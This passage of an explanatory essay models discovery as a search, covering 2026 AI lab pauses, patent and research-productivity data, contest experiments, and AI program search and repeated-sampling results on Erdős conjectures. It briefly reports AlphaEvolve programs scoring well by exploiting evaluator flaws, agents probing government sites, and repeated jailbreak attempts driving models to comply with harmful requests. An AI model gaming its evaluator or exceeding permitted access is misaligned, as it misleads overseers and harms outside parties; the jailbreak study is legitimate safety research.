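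This holds when *t* is short compared with the expected wait. The exact delay is (1 − e^(−(1−*s*)*Ht*)) × *s*/((1 − *s*)*H*). If the expected wait is five years and laboratories doing 40 per cent of the search stop for a year, the delay is 4.5 months, while the simple formula gives 4.8. If they never resume, the expected wait rises from five years to 8.3.

A short pause also barely lowers a laboratory's chance of winning. With the same five-year wait, a laboratory with 30 per cent of the search has a 30 per cent chance of being first. A two-week pause lowers this to 29.8 per cent, and a one-year pause lowers it to 26 per cent.

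In 2026 two leading AI companies paused some of their work for safety reasons. OpenAI (September 2026) reports in *Path to Astra* that it halted deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic (August 2026) reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

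Nobody knows either company's share of the search for a decisive AI design, such as one for AGI. If OpenAI's share were 30 per cent and the two-week halt had stopped all its research, the expected date of discovery would have been about four days later. The halt stopped only part of that research, so the delay was probably shorter.

In September, OpenAI began a broader pause that covered training and much other use of its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the company will resume training only when it is confident it has additional safeguards. If this pause lasted three months, the delay would be just under a month under the same assumptions.

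A longer delay requires more laboratories to slow down. With a five-year wait, if one company doing 30 per cent of the search worked at half speed for a year, it would delay the discovery by less than two months. If companies doing 90 per cent of the search did the same, the delay would be about five months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally.

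Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Evaluators reduce the search rate only if their findings lead a company to stop something. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has implied that the industry doesn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

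The formula assumes that a paused laboratory does no work, but its researchers can still analyse old results and plan new experiments. If they catch up afterwards, the delay is shorter than *st*. The delay is also shorter if the laboratory was mostly repeating what others were doing, because *s* should count only attempts that nobody else would have made.

The delay also depends on how fast the search rate is growing. If the rate grows by 30 per cent a year and the discovery is five years away, the attempts missed today are only a small part of the total, and making them up at the later, faster rate takes about a quarter of *st*. But if the pause sets back the laboratory's whole expansion, so that it reaches every later stage *t* years late, the delay is again about *st*.

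Rivals may also change their spending, and the two patent-race models predict opposite changes. Suppose two of the five laboratories in the earlier table had never entered the race. If laboratories pay at the start, each of the other three spends $91 million instead of $66 million, which makes up for part of the loss. If they pay as they go, each spends about 12 per cent less, which delays the discovery further than the loss of two laboratories alone would. These results apply only to a pause long enough for rivals to plan around it. A few weeks is too short for most companies to change their budgets.

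## The historical record: attempts, research effort and results

A forecaster could try to estimate a success density from past inventions. Histories contain counts of attempts, but these measure different things and nearly all come from searches that succeeded. Statistics on patents and research spending cover far more cases but seldom record attempts.

### Famous counts

The table lists figures that popular accounts of invention often repeat. Most are traditional round numbers, and they are useful mainly for showing how much the meaning of "attempt" varies.

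| Search | Figure often quoted | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Alwin Mittasch's team at the chemical company BASF: a catalyst for making ammonia | About 20,000 | Test runs over more than a decade, on a few thousand materials |
| Paul Ehrlich's laboratory: an arsenic compound against syphilis | 606 | The laboratory's label for the compound |
| Wilbur and Orville Wright: wing shapes | Up to 200 | Small models in a wind tunnel |
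| Thomas Edison: a filament for the light bulb | More than 1,000 | Failures, according to tradition |
| Drug discovery today | Up to millions | Molecules in one screening programme |

Before Mittasch's tests, Fritz Haber had made ammonia with osmium and uranium, but neither metal was suitable for large-scale production. Mittasch's team found a good iron-based catalyst within about a year and ran most of its 20,000 tests afterwards, looking for something better. The tests were therefore mainly a search for records, in which each new success is harder to achieve than the last, rather than a wait for a first success.

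Ehrlich's chemists made compound 606 in 1907, but an assistant wrongly dismissed it as ineffective. Sahachiro Hata retested it in 1909 and found that it worked. In the basic model, researchers save time by not repeating failed attempts, but here they would have missed the drug if Hata had not retested it. The number 606 may not be a count of the compounds made, since some accounts take it to mean the sixth compound in the sixth group.

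The Wright brothers tested wings separately from the rest of the aircraft. They measured the lift and drag of each model wing and used the results to design a full-sized one, so each test produced measurements rather than a success or a failure.

Edison's filament was also only one part of his lamp design. A filament that burns out in a poor vacuum may last in a better one, so the number of failures depended partly on how good his vacuum pumps were. Yin and colleagues repeat the story that he failed more than a thousand times, but give no source for it.

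The number of attempts per approved drug depends on the stage at which counting starts. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) describes companies screening up to millions of molecules for an effect on a biological target, such as a protein. Companies usually patent the few that survive this stage before testing them in people. The industry often quotes 5,000 to 10,000 compounds per approved drug, which presumably leaves out most of the molecules in large automated screens. Either figure could be appropriate, but only if the search rate counts attempts from the same stage.

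### Searches that leave no count

We can learn little about the success density from even a careful count of attempts if we only have counts from successful searches. Suppose 100,000 teams each work on a different problem and give up if their first 1,000 attempts fail. The table shows what a historian would find if only the successful teams left records.

| True chance of success per attempt | Teams that succeed | Average number of attempts by those teams |
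|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 63,000 | 418 |
| One in 10,000 | 9,500 | 492 |
| One in a million | 100 | 500 |

The chance of success per attempt differs a thousandfold between the first row and the last, but the successful teams' histories look almost the same. When success is very unlikely, successful teams average about half the number of attempts at which teams give up, so the average reflects how long teams persist rather than how hard the problem is. To estimate the chance correctly, the historian would have to divide the number of successes by the total number of attempts, including those of teams that gave up.

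Yin and colleagues' data on grant applications, start-ups and terrorist attacks also include people and groups who never succeeded. They counted a person or group as unsuccessful if their last failure was at least five years old. In all three data sets, the unsuccessful group was about as large as the successful one, and its members had failed about as many times. Someone who looked only at the successful group would therefore overestimate the chance of success per attempt by a factor of about two.

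Persistence may still matter, even though the two groups failed a similar number of times. They would also have failed equally often if everyone had the same chance of success at each attempt and the same chance of giving up after each failure. Those who gave up might have succeeded if they had continued.

### Do people learn from their failures?

In these data, performance improved before a success, but long runs of failures were more common than luck alone would produce. Learning doesn't explain the long runs either, because people who improve with each failure should need fewer attempts.

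Yin and colleagues measured performance by reviewers' scores for grants, the money investors put into start-ups, and the number of people wounded in attacks. Those who eventually succeeded did better at their second attempt than at their first, while the group that never succeeded showed no such improvement. For grants, the successful group's improvement was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

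By the second failure, the two groups already differed measurably in how quickly they tried again. Yin and colleagues could use timing alone to predict, with some success, which grant applicants would eventually win.

These patterns suggest that success depends on more than the luck of the final attempt. However, Yin and colleagues sorted people by their eventual outcome. If some applicants are better placed to improve, perhaps because they have more colleagues or money, they will improve early and succeed later even if they learn nothing special from failure. Applicants who are losing interest may also take longer to try again. Yin and colleagues doubt that the unsuccessful group was simply putting its effort elsewhere, because the same pattern appears in three very different activities.

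Forecasters should consider how attempts are changing as well as how many there have been. Two fields with the same number of failed attempts have different prospects if only one is making better and more frequent attempts.

### Patents as traces of a search

Patents record successes across the whole economy, and the technologies they combine give some evidence of how inventors search. About 60 per cent of new US patents bring together a set of technology codes that no earlier patent had combined, and the rest reuse an existing combination. Youn and colleagues find that these shares have barely changed in almost two centuries.

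Inventors use a few combinations very often and most of them rarely. Among the popular ones, the share used more than a given number of times falls by a factor of about 250 when that number rises tenfold. If inventors chose combinations at random, the number of uses would cluster around an average, and they would hardly ever reuse a combination. Youn and colleagues put the chance of randomly picking the same one twice at about one in 10,000, at a time when there were 10,000 codes.

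Youn and colleagues find that inventors don't use older codes noticeably more often than newer ones, which is evidence against the explanation that old technologies have had more time to accumulate uses. Some technologies may instead be more useful than others, or easier to combine.

Much of the reuse probably comes from improvements to existing inventions, which inventors can also patent. This fits the theory that short steps from a working design are more likely to succeed than long jumps. Even important inventions can combine closely related technologies. The patent on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources, carries 24 codes, 20 of them in the same broad class.

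The balance between short and long steps has changed over time. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes had all their codes in one class. This share fell to about 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War and has since returned to about half.

New building blocks for inventions have become rarer. The number of codes used to classify patented technologies grew as fast as the number of patents until about 1870, then grew much more slowly, while inventors kept finding new combinations of codes at the old rate. In the nineteenth century almost half of all patents had a single code, compared with about 12 per cent now.

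Teng finds a similar pattern in medicine, where the building blocks are easier to define. Chemists can divide a drug molecule into *functional groups*, clusters of atoms that determine many of its properties. Among new anti-allergic drugs patented between 1990 and 2010, 79 per cent combined known groups in a new way, and 13 per cent introduced a new group. The share with new groups has fallen over time. Drugs with new groups tend to be more valuable, judging by stock prices and how often later patents cite them. Teng makes this comparison only among drugs that reached clinical trials.

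In Teng's economic model of this market, if companies could no longer recombine known groups, growth would fall by 80 per cent in the short run and eventually stop. A search can therefore continue when new building blocks are scarce, as long as enough untried combinations work.

The patent record is good evidence against random search, but it can't show what share of combinations work, because it leaves out the ones that failed. The 40 per cent reuse rate doesn't measure duplication. Two patents with the same codes can describe quite different designs, and an inventor has to show that a design is new to get a patent.

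### How much research does progress take?

Economists have therefore turned to a different measure, the amount of research needed to keep a technology improving at a given rate. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with the rate of improvement for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy. It defines research productivity as the rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers, which it estimates by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

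If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever. Bloom and colleagues find that productivity has fallen almost everywhere they look. The following figures come from their 2017 working paper, except those on crop yields and crop research effort, which come from Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*.

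| Area | Progress | Change in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, since the early 1970s | Density doubles every two years | Up 18-fold | Down 6.8 per cent a year |
| Four major crops, 1969 to 2009 | Yields rise 1.5 per cent a year | Up 6-fold to 24-fold | Down about 5 per cent a year |
| Cancer and heart disease | Fewer deaths | Rising | Down at a similar rate to crops |
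| US economy, since the 1930s | Productivity growth stable or slower | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold, or 5.1 per cent a year |

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure progress by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity reflects the 23-fold rise in research effort, and slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two.

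Bloom and colleagues chose areas with good data, so the results for individual areas might be unrepresentative. They also studied companies listed on the stock market. Research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of these companies, by about 10 per cent a year on average, although the company data are less reliable.

The annual declines for chips and crops are similar, but the research needed grows far more with each doubling of crop yields than with each doubling of chip density. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, a three-million-fold increase, and each doubling needed about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. Crop yields rose by only about 80 per cent in 40 years, while the research needed for each further percentage gain rose at least sixfold. At that rate, once yields had doubled, the next percentage gain would take between eight and forty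 times as much research.

We can express this difference as the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. This ratio, which also matters in forecasts of AI software research, is about 0.2 for chips and between 3 and 5 for crops. In Kortum's model, constant growth needs ever more research because records become harder to set, and the ratio equals the exponent *β* of the Pareto tail. Good designs would then become rarer much more slowly in chips than in crops. This reading assumes that attempts grow in step with research effort, which these data can't confirm.

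Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage. They acknowledge that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A constant number of researchers might still add the same number of transistors, or bushels per acre, every year, but the paper's measure would record this as a decline in research productivity.

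### More patents for the same money

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separate two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine, firms turning research into ideas and then turning those ideas into growth. Fort and colleagues used patents to measure ideas, and matched them to confidential census records of almost all US private employers from 1977 to 2021.

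They find that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. To check whether firms were just patenting more trivial inventions, they also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, and citations by other firms. Both measures ended higher relative to research spending, although breakthroughs surged during the personal computer and internet boom and then dropped sharply before recovering.

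For companies listed on the stock market, by contrast, patents per research dollar ended below their starting level. This matters because many earlier studies used only listed companies, whose share of patents fell from 63 to 55 per cent. Another common focus was manufacturing firms, whose share of breakthroughs fell from 73 to 12 per cent, while software, telecommunications and other information companies became much more important.

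Fort and colleagues then found that when a given firm raised its research spending by 10 per cent, its patents rose by 2.5 per cent in the late 1970s and by 4.6 per cent at the end of the period. The link may not be causal, since a firm with a promising project may spend more because it expects to patent something. But this bias could explain the increase from 2.5 to 4.6 per cent only if it had grown over time.

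They also tested whether firms have produced fewer patents over time for reasons unrelated to their own spending. They found a clear long-term decline in only two of 18 combinations of data and measures, but one of those two was the most direct comparison, between patents and reported research spending.

Patent growth became associated with larger gains in sales per worker. In the late 1970s, if a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points more. By 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. But growth from causes common to all firms declined from the 1990s onwards.

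### How both findings can be right

In the data of both Fort and colleagues and Bloom and colleagues, research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, so growth per research dollar fell to about a third of its earlier level. Patents per dollar can rise even as growth per dollar falls. If patents per dollar rose by half, the number of patents rose more than fourfold, and growth per patent fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level.

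Part of the explanation is that growth is measured as a percentage of the existing stock. A firm with 100 patents needs ten more to expand its stock by 10 per cent, but a firm with 1,000 needs 100. Fort and colleagues point out that more research can raise the number of new patents without raising the growth rate of the stock. Measuring ideas by patent counts will then show success, while measuring them by percentage growth will show diminishing returns.

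This can't be the whole explanation, because Fort and colleagues find that the total US stock of patents also grew faster over the period. They suggest that ideas may spread less easily between firms, perhaps because large companies have become better at excluding rivals. US firms have also moved production abroad, so their domestic sales may not reflect all the benefits of their research.

*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* puts more of the blame on markets. Plant breeders might produce better seeds every year, but yields would stall if farmers didn't buy them. The essay cites evidence that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. It also cites a finding that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen, from an earlier version of the study by Fort and colleagues. The essay takes this as a sign that markets reward good technology less than they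 used to, but it could also mean that the average patent now represents a smaller advance.

Chip density is a technical measure, so seeds that farmers don't buy would not explain why doubling it takes far more researchers than it used to. The findings of Fort and colleagues don't rule out diminishing returns within a field like this, because firms can move to new fields as old ones become harder. They interpret the surge in breakthroughs during the computer boom this way, and connect it with Evenson and Kislev's theory that basic research opens up new possibilities for applied research.

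A measure of growth is too broad for forecasting a single discovery, because the search for a first working design ends in the laboratory, before any customer has bought it. Patents come closer to that moment, but patent counts include thousands of small successes, and inventors may get better at making small advances without getting any closer to a large one.

### What falling research productivity says about the search

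We would expect research productivity to fall if researchers find the easy designs first and use them up, but several other changes would produce the same statistics.

Some of the extra researchers may be repeating each other's work. If the effective search rate is proportional to the square root of research effort, an 18-fold increase in researchers raises it only 4.2-fold. Duplication would then explain a 4.2-fold fall in productivity per researcher in chips, leaving another 4.2-fold fall to other causes. Duplication could explain the entire fall only if the extra researchers contributed nothing.

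The 4.6 per cent response that Fort and colleagues find measures how a single firm's patents change with its own spending. It doesn't measure duplication across a whole field, which also depends on what the firm's rivals do.

Competition can waste research in another way. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) find that the returns to research in US manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, even though overall productivity growth stagnated. They conclude that research now becomes obsolete sooner because firms overtake each other faster. A firm that loses its technical lead every three years instead of every six needs twice as many improvements to stay ahead, and much of its research only replaces lost advantages.

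Each attempt may also need more research effort than before. Bloom and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones's finding that inventors are now older when they get their first patent and work in larger teams, which suggests they have more to learn before they can contribute. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) argue that the real shortage is of research equipment. They estimate that equipment and researchers are poor substitutes for each other, so hiring more people helps little unless laboratories expand too. They also measure output in patents, and find that the productivity of research workers rose by about 1 per cent a year.

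The mix of researchers and firms can change as well. Fort and colleagues mention work by Ekerdt and Wu in which average productivity falls for a time as more people of differing abilities move into research. Lehr finds that research resources have become less efficiently distributed among firms. Neither change is evidence of how many good designs remain.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. Suppose chip companies had stopped adding researchers in 2014. If good designs had been running out, each doubling would take about 14 per cent longer than the one before, and the tenth would take about seven years instead of two. If duplication were the only problem, density would keep doubling every two years, and the companies could have cut their research staff with little effect.

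If attempts have become more expensive, a cheaper way of testing would restore the old rate of progress. To check this explanation, economists would need to know how many designs researchers tested each year as well as how much they spent. Few industries publish these counts, which is one reason to study searches that let a computer record every attempt.

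## Experiments in which every attempt can be counted

For some searches, computers log and score every attempt, including those of people who never succeed. Researchers have used these records to study how people search, when they should share unfinished work, and how many rivals should work on a problem. More recently, AI systems have done the searching themselves, so researchers can repeat an attempt thousands of times and see how much the extra attempts achieve.

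### How people respond to success and failure

Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014), in *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, gave people in a laboratory a design task based on the NK model, in which interactions between components create local peaks. They varied the task's complexity and recorded how far each new design was from the current one.

People made small changes to their current design after a success, and moved gradually further from it after failures. Complexity affected how far they searched only indirectly, by changing how often they succeeded.

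This resembles Lobo and Macready's advice that firms should search far from a poor technology and close to a good one. However, Billinger and colleagues found that people explored too much, because they gave up on local improvements too soon. Suppose a design has ten yes-or-no components, and exactly one of the ten possible single changes would improve it. Someone who tries three of these changes at random and then moves to a very different design misses the improvement 70 per cent of the time.

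### Sharing results during the search

People who see each other's results can build on the best ones, but they may all work on the same design. Earlier simulations had suggested that groups solve complex problems better when information travels slowly, because members explore longer before they copy one another.

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 web experiments, each with a group of 16 people. Groups that shared results did better than people who searched alone. Networks that spread information quickly also did better than slower ones, even though the problem had features that were supposed to favour slow networks.

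In 16 competitions among data scientists, by contrast, the groups with slow networks found better solutions every time. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* offers a way to reconcile such results. Fast networks do better if members follow the solution that most others propose. Slow networks do better if members copy whoever is doing best, because members of a fast network who do this soon stop exploring.

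In *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) studied sharing in a more realistic search. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, to write software for researchers at Harvard Medical School. The software had to identify the gene segments that make up each of a large number of genetic sequences. Members had two weeks, and the platform automatically scored each submission for speed and accuracy.

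Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the members by skill, then went down the ranking three at a time, randomly assigning one member to each of three groups. In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end. In the open group, everyone could read each submission immediately. The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
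| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score, out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score that the top tenth reached | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group produced the best software with less than a third as many attempts as the closed group. If all 418 submissions in those two groups had been independent draws from the same distribution, the closed group would have had a 76 per cent chance of producing the best one. The open group could have won by luck, but its scores also rose together, as we would expect if people were building on the leading code. Of the 33 people who submitted anything, 30 had read other people's submissions, an average of 34 each.

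In Akcigit and Liu's model, where rivals keep their dead ends secret, sharing them would save effort because rivals would stop repeating each other's failures. Here, sharing also let people start from each other's successes, which changes the distribution that new attempts are drawn from.

But sharing also reduced effort. Fewer people took part in the open group, and those who did reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14 in the closed group. They also tried fewer approaches. Three experts classified the code by which of ten techniques it used. Of the 1,024 possible combinations, the three groups together tried 56.

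Every submission in the open group used an approach that ranked in the top half by the best score anyone achieved with it. This is partly because the open group's own high scores raised the rank of the approaches it used. Still, a group that converges early is more likely to miss a good approach that nobody has tried. The open group also made fewer submissions, which probably explains some of the lost variety.

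Boudreau and Lakhani tested each set of rules only once and warn that sharing may not produce better solutions elsewhere. The mixed group's results are somewhat reassuring, because the group fell between the other two in participation, submissions, approaches and best score.

The prizes also differed. In the open group, half the money went to people whose code the winners said they had used, so the prizes for the best final code were half as large. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent research, adds that people in the closed group had no real way to get credit for helping others. The experiment therefore can't show exactly why people in the open group worked less.

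### When extra rivals help

In some economic models of contests, the best number of competitors is two, because people try less hard when they are unlikely to win. Yet organisers often let anyone enter. Netflix, for example, received entries from 5,169 people and teams when it offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) is an observational study that examines this disagreement using TopCoder's records of 9,661 contests on 645 problems. TopCoder divided the entrants at each event into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who competed for prizes mainly within their own room. Every room in a division got the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them, so rooms of different sizes worked on the same problem. From 2004, TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random, but the researchers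 did not control the room sizes.

In larger rooms, scores were lower across the whole distribution, but the best score fell less than the rest. Boudreau and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. Each person has less reason to try hard, but the room has more chances of producing an exceptional result. The first effect was stronger for problems that needed only one area of knowledge, such as geometry. For problems that combined several areas, where the right approach was less obvious, extra competitors raised the best score.

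Uncertainty affects whether adding competitors raises the best score. In an invented example where scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of 20 scores is a third of a standard deviation higher than the expected best of ten. If the ten extra competitors lower everyone's score by 5 points, the expected best score falls by 1.7 points when the standard deviation is 10, but rises by 4.9 points when it is 30. In the TopCoder data, uncertainty also weakened the effect of extra rivals on effort.

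Loury's race model likewise predicts that each competitor makes less effort when there are more rivals, while Lee and Wilde's predicts the opposite. The TopCoder results fit Loury's model better, but a short contest for the best score is a weak test of either model, since both describe a race to be first. All contestants also had the same 75 minutes, so Boudreau and colleagues had to infer effort from the scores.

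### Programs that search for designs

Computer scientists have automated the search for some kinds of design. An early goal was to find better architectures (arrangements of layers and connections) for neural networks. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2017) used one network to generate 12,800 architectures for recognising images. They trained and tested each one, and the best was close to the leading human designs.

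Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared a leading search method with random search of the same space. On a standard image test, random search found a network with an error rate of 2.85 per cent, while the leading method averaged 2.76 per cent. On a language test, random search did slightly better.

Random search came so close because experts had already narrowed the space to arrangements of parts that worked well. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained all of the roughly 423,000 architectures in one such space and found that most came within a few percentage points of the best. When the success density is this high, a clever search method can do little better than random search. To judge any search method, we therefore need to know how often random attempts succeed in the same space.

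Language models later made it practical to search among computer programs. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) describe FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that does this. A person writes the outline of a program and an *evaluator*, a second program that runs each candidate and scores the result. The language model writes new versions of the key part of the program, using earlier high-scoring versions as examples.

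In one problem, FunSearch had to choose as many points as possible from a grid without any three being in line. The grid had eight dimensions with three positions in each, or 6,561 points in all. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, compared with a previous record of 496.

AlphaEvolve, its successor, can rewrite whole programs and use evaluations that take hours. Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity. Sakana AI released a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, later that year.

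| System | Candidates tried | Example of a gain | What the evaluator had to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | About a million | 512 grid points instead of 496 | That no three points are in line, and how many there are |
| AlphaEvolve | Typically thousands | 48 multiplications instead of 49 to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers | That the method gives the right product, and how many multiplications it uses |
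| ShinkaEvolve | About 150 | A slightly better packing of 26 circles in a square | That no circles overlap, and the sum of their radii |

The number of candidates fell sharply, probably in part because better language models generate better programs. In the basic model's terms, this raises the success density among the designs tried. But the problems differ, so the table doesn't measure the size of this improvement.

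Most of the gains are also small improvements on known results, and they depend on an evaluator without loopholes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Some of its programs scored well by exploiting flaws in the evaluator without solving the problem.

### One problem and many problems

An AI system can also attempt the same problem repeatedly, and its answers vary because its output is partly random. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains an apparent contradiction in the results of such repeated sampling.

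Let *p* be the chance that one attempt solves a particular problem. The chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially as *k* increases. But the average failure rate across a set of problems often falls only as a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts reduces it by the same factor.

The explanation is that *p* differs between problems. After many attempts, nearly all the remaining failures are on problems with a very small *p*, for which (1 − *p*)^*k* is close to e^(−*kp*). Suppose that near zero the density of problems with a given *p* is *Cp*^(*b*−1), where *C* and *b* are positive constants. The average failure rate is then approximately

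∫ *Cp*^(*b*−1) e^(−*kp*) d*p*.

Substituting *u* = *kp* turns this into *k*^(−*b*) times *C* ∫ *u*^(*b*−1) e^(−*u*) d*u*. The second factor doesn't depend on *k*, so the failure rate is proportional to *k*^(−*b*). Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions the failure rate follows such a power law only if the chances are distributed this way near zero.

The table compares a single problem that has a one in three chance of success with a set of problems that has the same average chance and a *b* of one half.

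| Attempts per problem | Chance that the single problem is unsolved | Average share of the set unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27% |
| 100 | About 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | Effectively zero | 2.8% |

The first few attempts solve the easy problems and leave the hard ones. After *k* attempts, the next attempt solves about a fraction *b*/*k* of the remaining problems, even though each problem's chance of being solved is the same on every attempt.

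Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation against two sets of data: many attempts by a family of language models called Pythia at 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts by researchers to make leading AI systems comply with 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with repeated attempts. The average failure rate followed a power law in every case but one. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, which complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very difficult requests to slow the fall in the average.

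A forecaster can therefore predict the benefit of further attempts from how *p* varies between problems. In tests on artificial data, this method estimated *b* with about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which fits a line to the average results.

However, the power law continues only if the tail of small chances does, and you can't tell from failures alone whether a chance is very small or zero. If 5 per cent of the problems are impossible for the system, the failure rate never falls below 5 per cent, however many attempts it makes.

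### Buying attempts at open problems

The research organisation Epoch AI has had AI systems make repeated attempts at problems that nobody had solved. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test with 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues such problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. To solve one, an AI system has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof.

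Five AI models each had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved five conjectures across all attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test.

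*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives the results for each conjecture. The first conjecture in the table dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest that Erdős left open.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
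| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | None |

So eleven times as much money bought two and a half times as many solutions, and even this overstates the benefit of the extra spending. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, and Epoch AI's system charged each attempt at about half the true price. The failed attempts in the original test actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by excluding a disproof of conjecture 1 that cost $405. If we include it, the original test solved three conjectures for about $37,000, and roughly $180,000 of further attempts solved only two more.

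The eight repeat solutions of conjectures 74 and 126 cost only about $1,300 in total, so most of the extra money went on failed attempts.

The successes are also concentrated on a few conjectures. Of the 192 attempts in the table, 14 succeeded, ten of them on two conjectures. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, we would expect the 14 successes to cover about 13 conjectures, but they cover five. Astra's chance per attempt must therefore vary widely between conjectures, from close to one for conjecture 74 to very low for many of the others. This kind of variation can produce a power law.

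There are too few attempts to estimate *b*. If a conjecture has a 10 per cent chance of being solved per attempt, three attempts will all fail 73 per cent of the time. Another dozen attempts at each of the 56 unsolved conjectures might therefore solve many of them or none. The further attempts also had a different budget and set-up. Four of the successes cost more than $300, so some of the gain came from letting attempts run longer.

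Adamczewski and Bloom estimate from the original test that a solution costs about $10,000 on average, but the cost for a particular conjecture can be very different. Someone who spent another $10,000 on conjecture 74 could expect dozens more disproofs, while the same sum spent on an unsolved one might achieve nothing. Repeating the test on the whole list would probably produce the same two solutions again.

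Repeat solutions give some evidence about how many different designs work. After a brief examination, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of conjecture 74 used three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of conjecture 126 also used three. The two disproofs of conjecture 1 were essentially the same.

They also describe an earlier search by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose AI system tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. That 2.5 per cent success rate is close to Astra's 3 per cent, but those statements varied much more in difficulty and some were variants of the same problem.

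By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Astra had failed to solve at least 12 of the 17 in Epoch AI's attempts. A better model may therefore achieve more than many further attempts with an older one. To separate the effect of a better model from that of more attempts, we would need to know how many attempts OpenAI made and what they cost.

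Most announcements of mathematical results by AI have the same gap. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes but not failures. A list of solved problems therefore can't give a success rate, just as a list of successful inventors can't if their failed rivals left no records.

### The need for a cheap test

All these searches had a quick and reliable way to tell whether an attempt had worked, which is unusual even in mathematics. Two other collections of open problems, HorizonMath and Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, include only problems whose solutions, such as a graph with certain properties, are hard to find but easy for a computer to check. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems instead ask for a proof of a general statement.

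Automatic checks can also be wrong. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from its collection because the checking programs might not recognise correct solutions. It estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of the problems in the collection have no solution of the required kind, so a search for one would never end.

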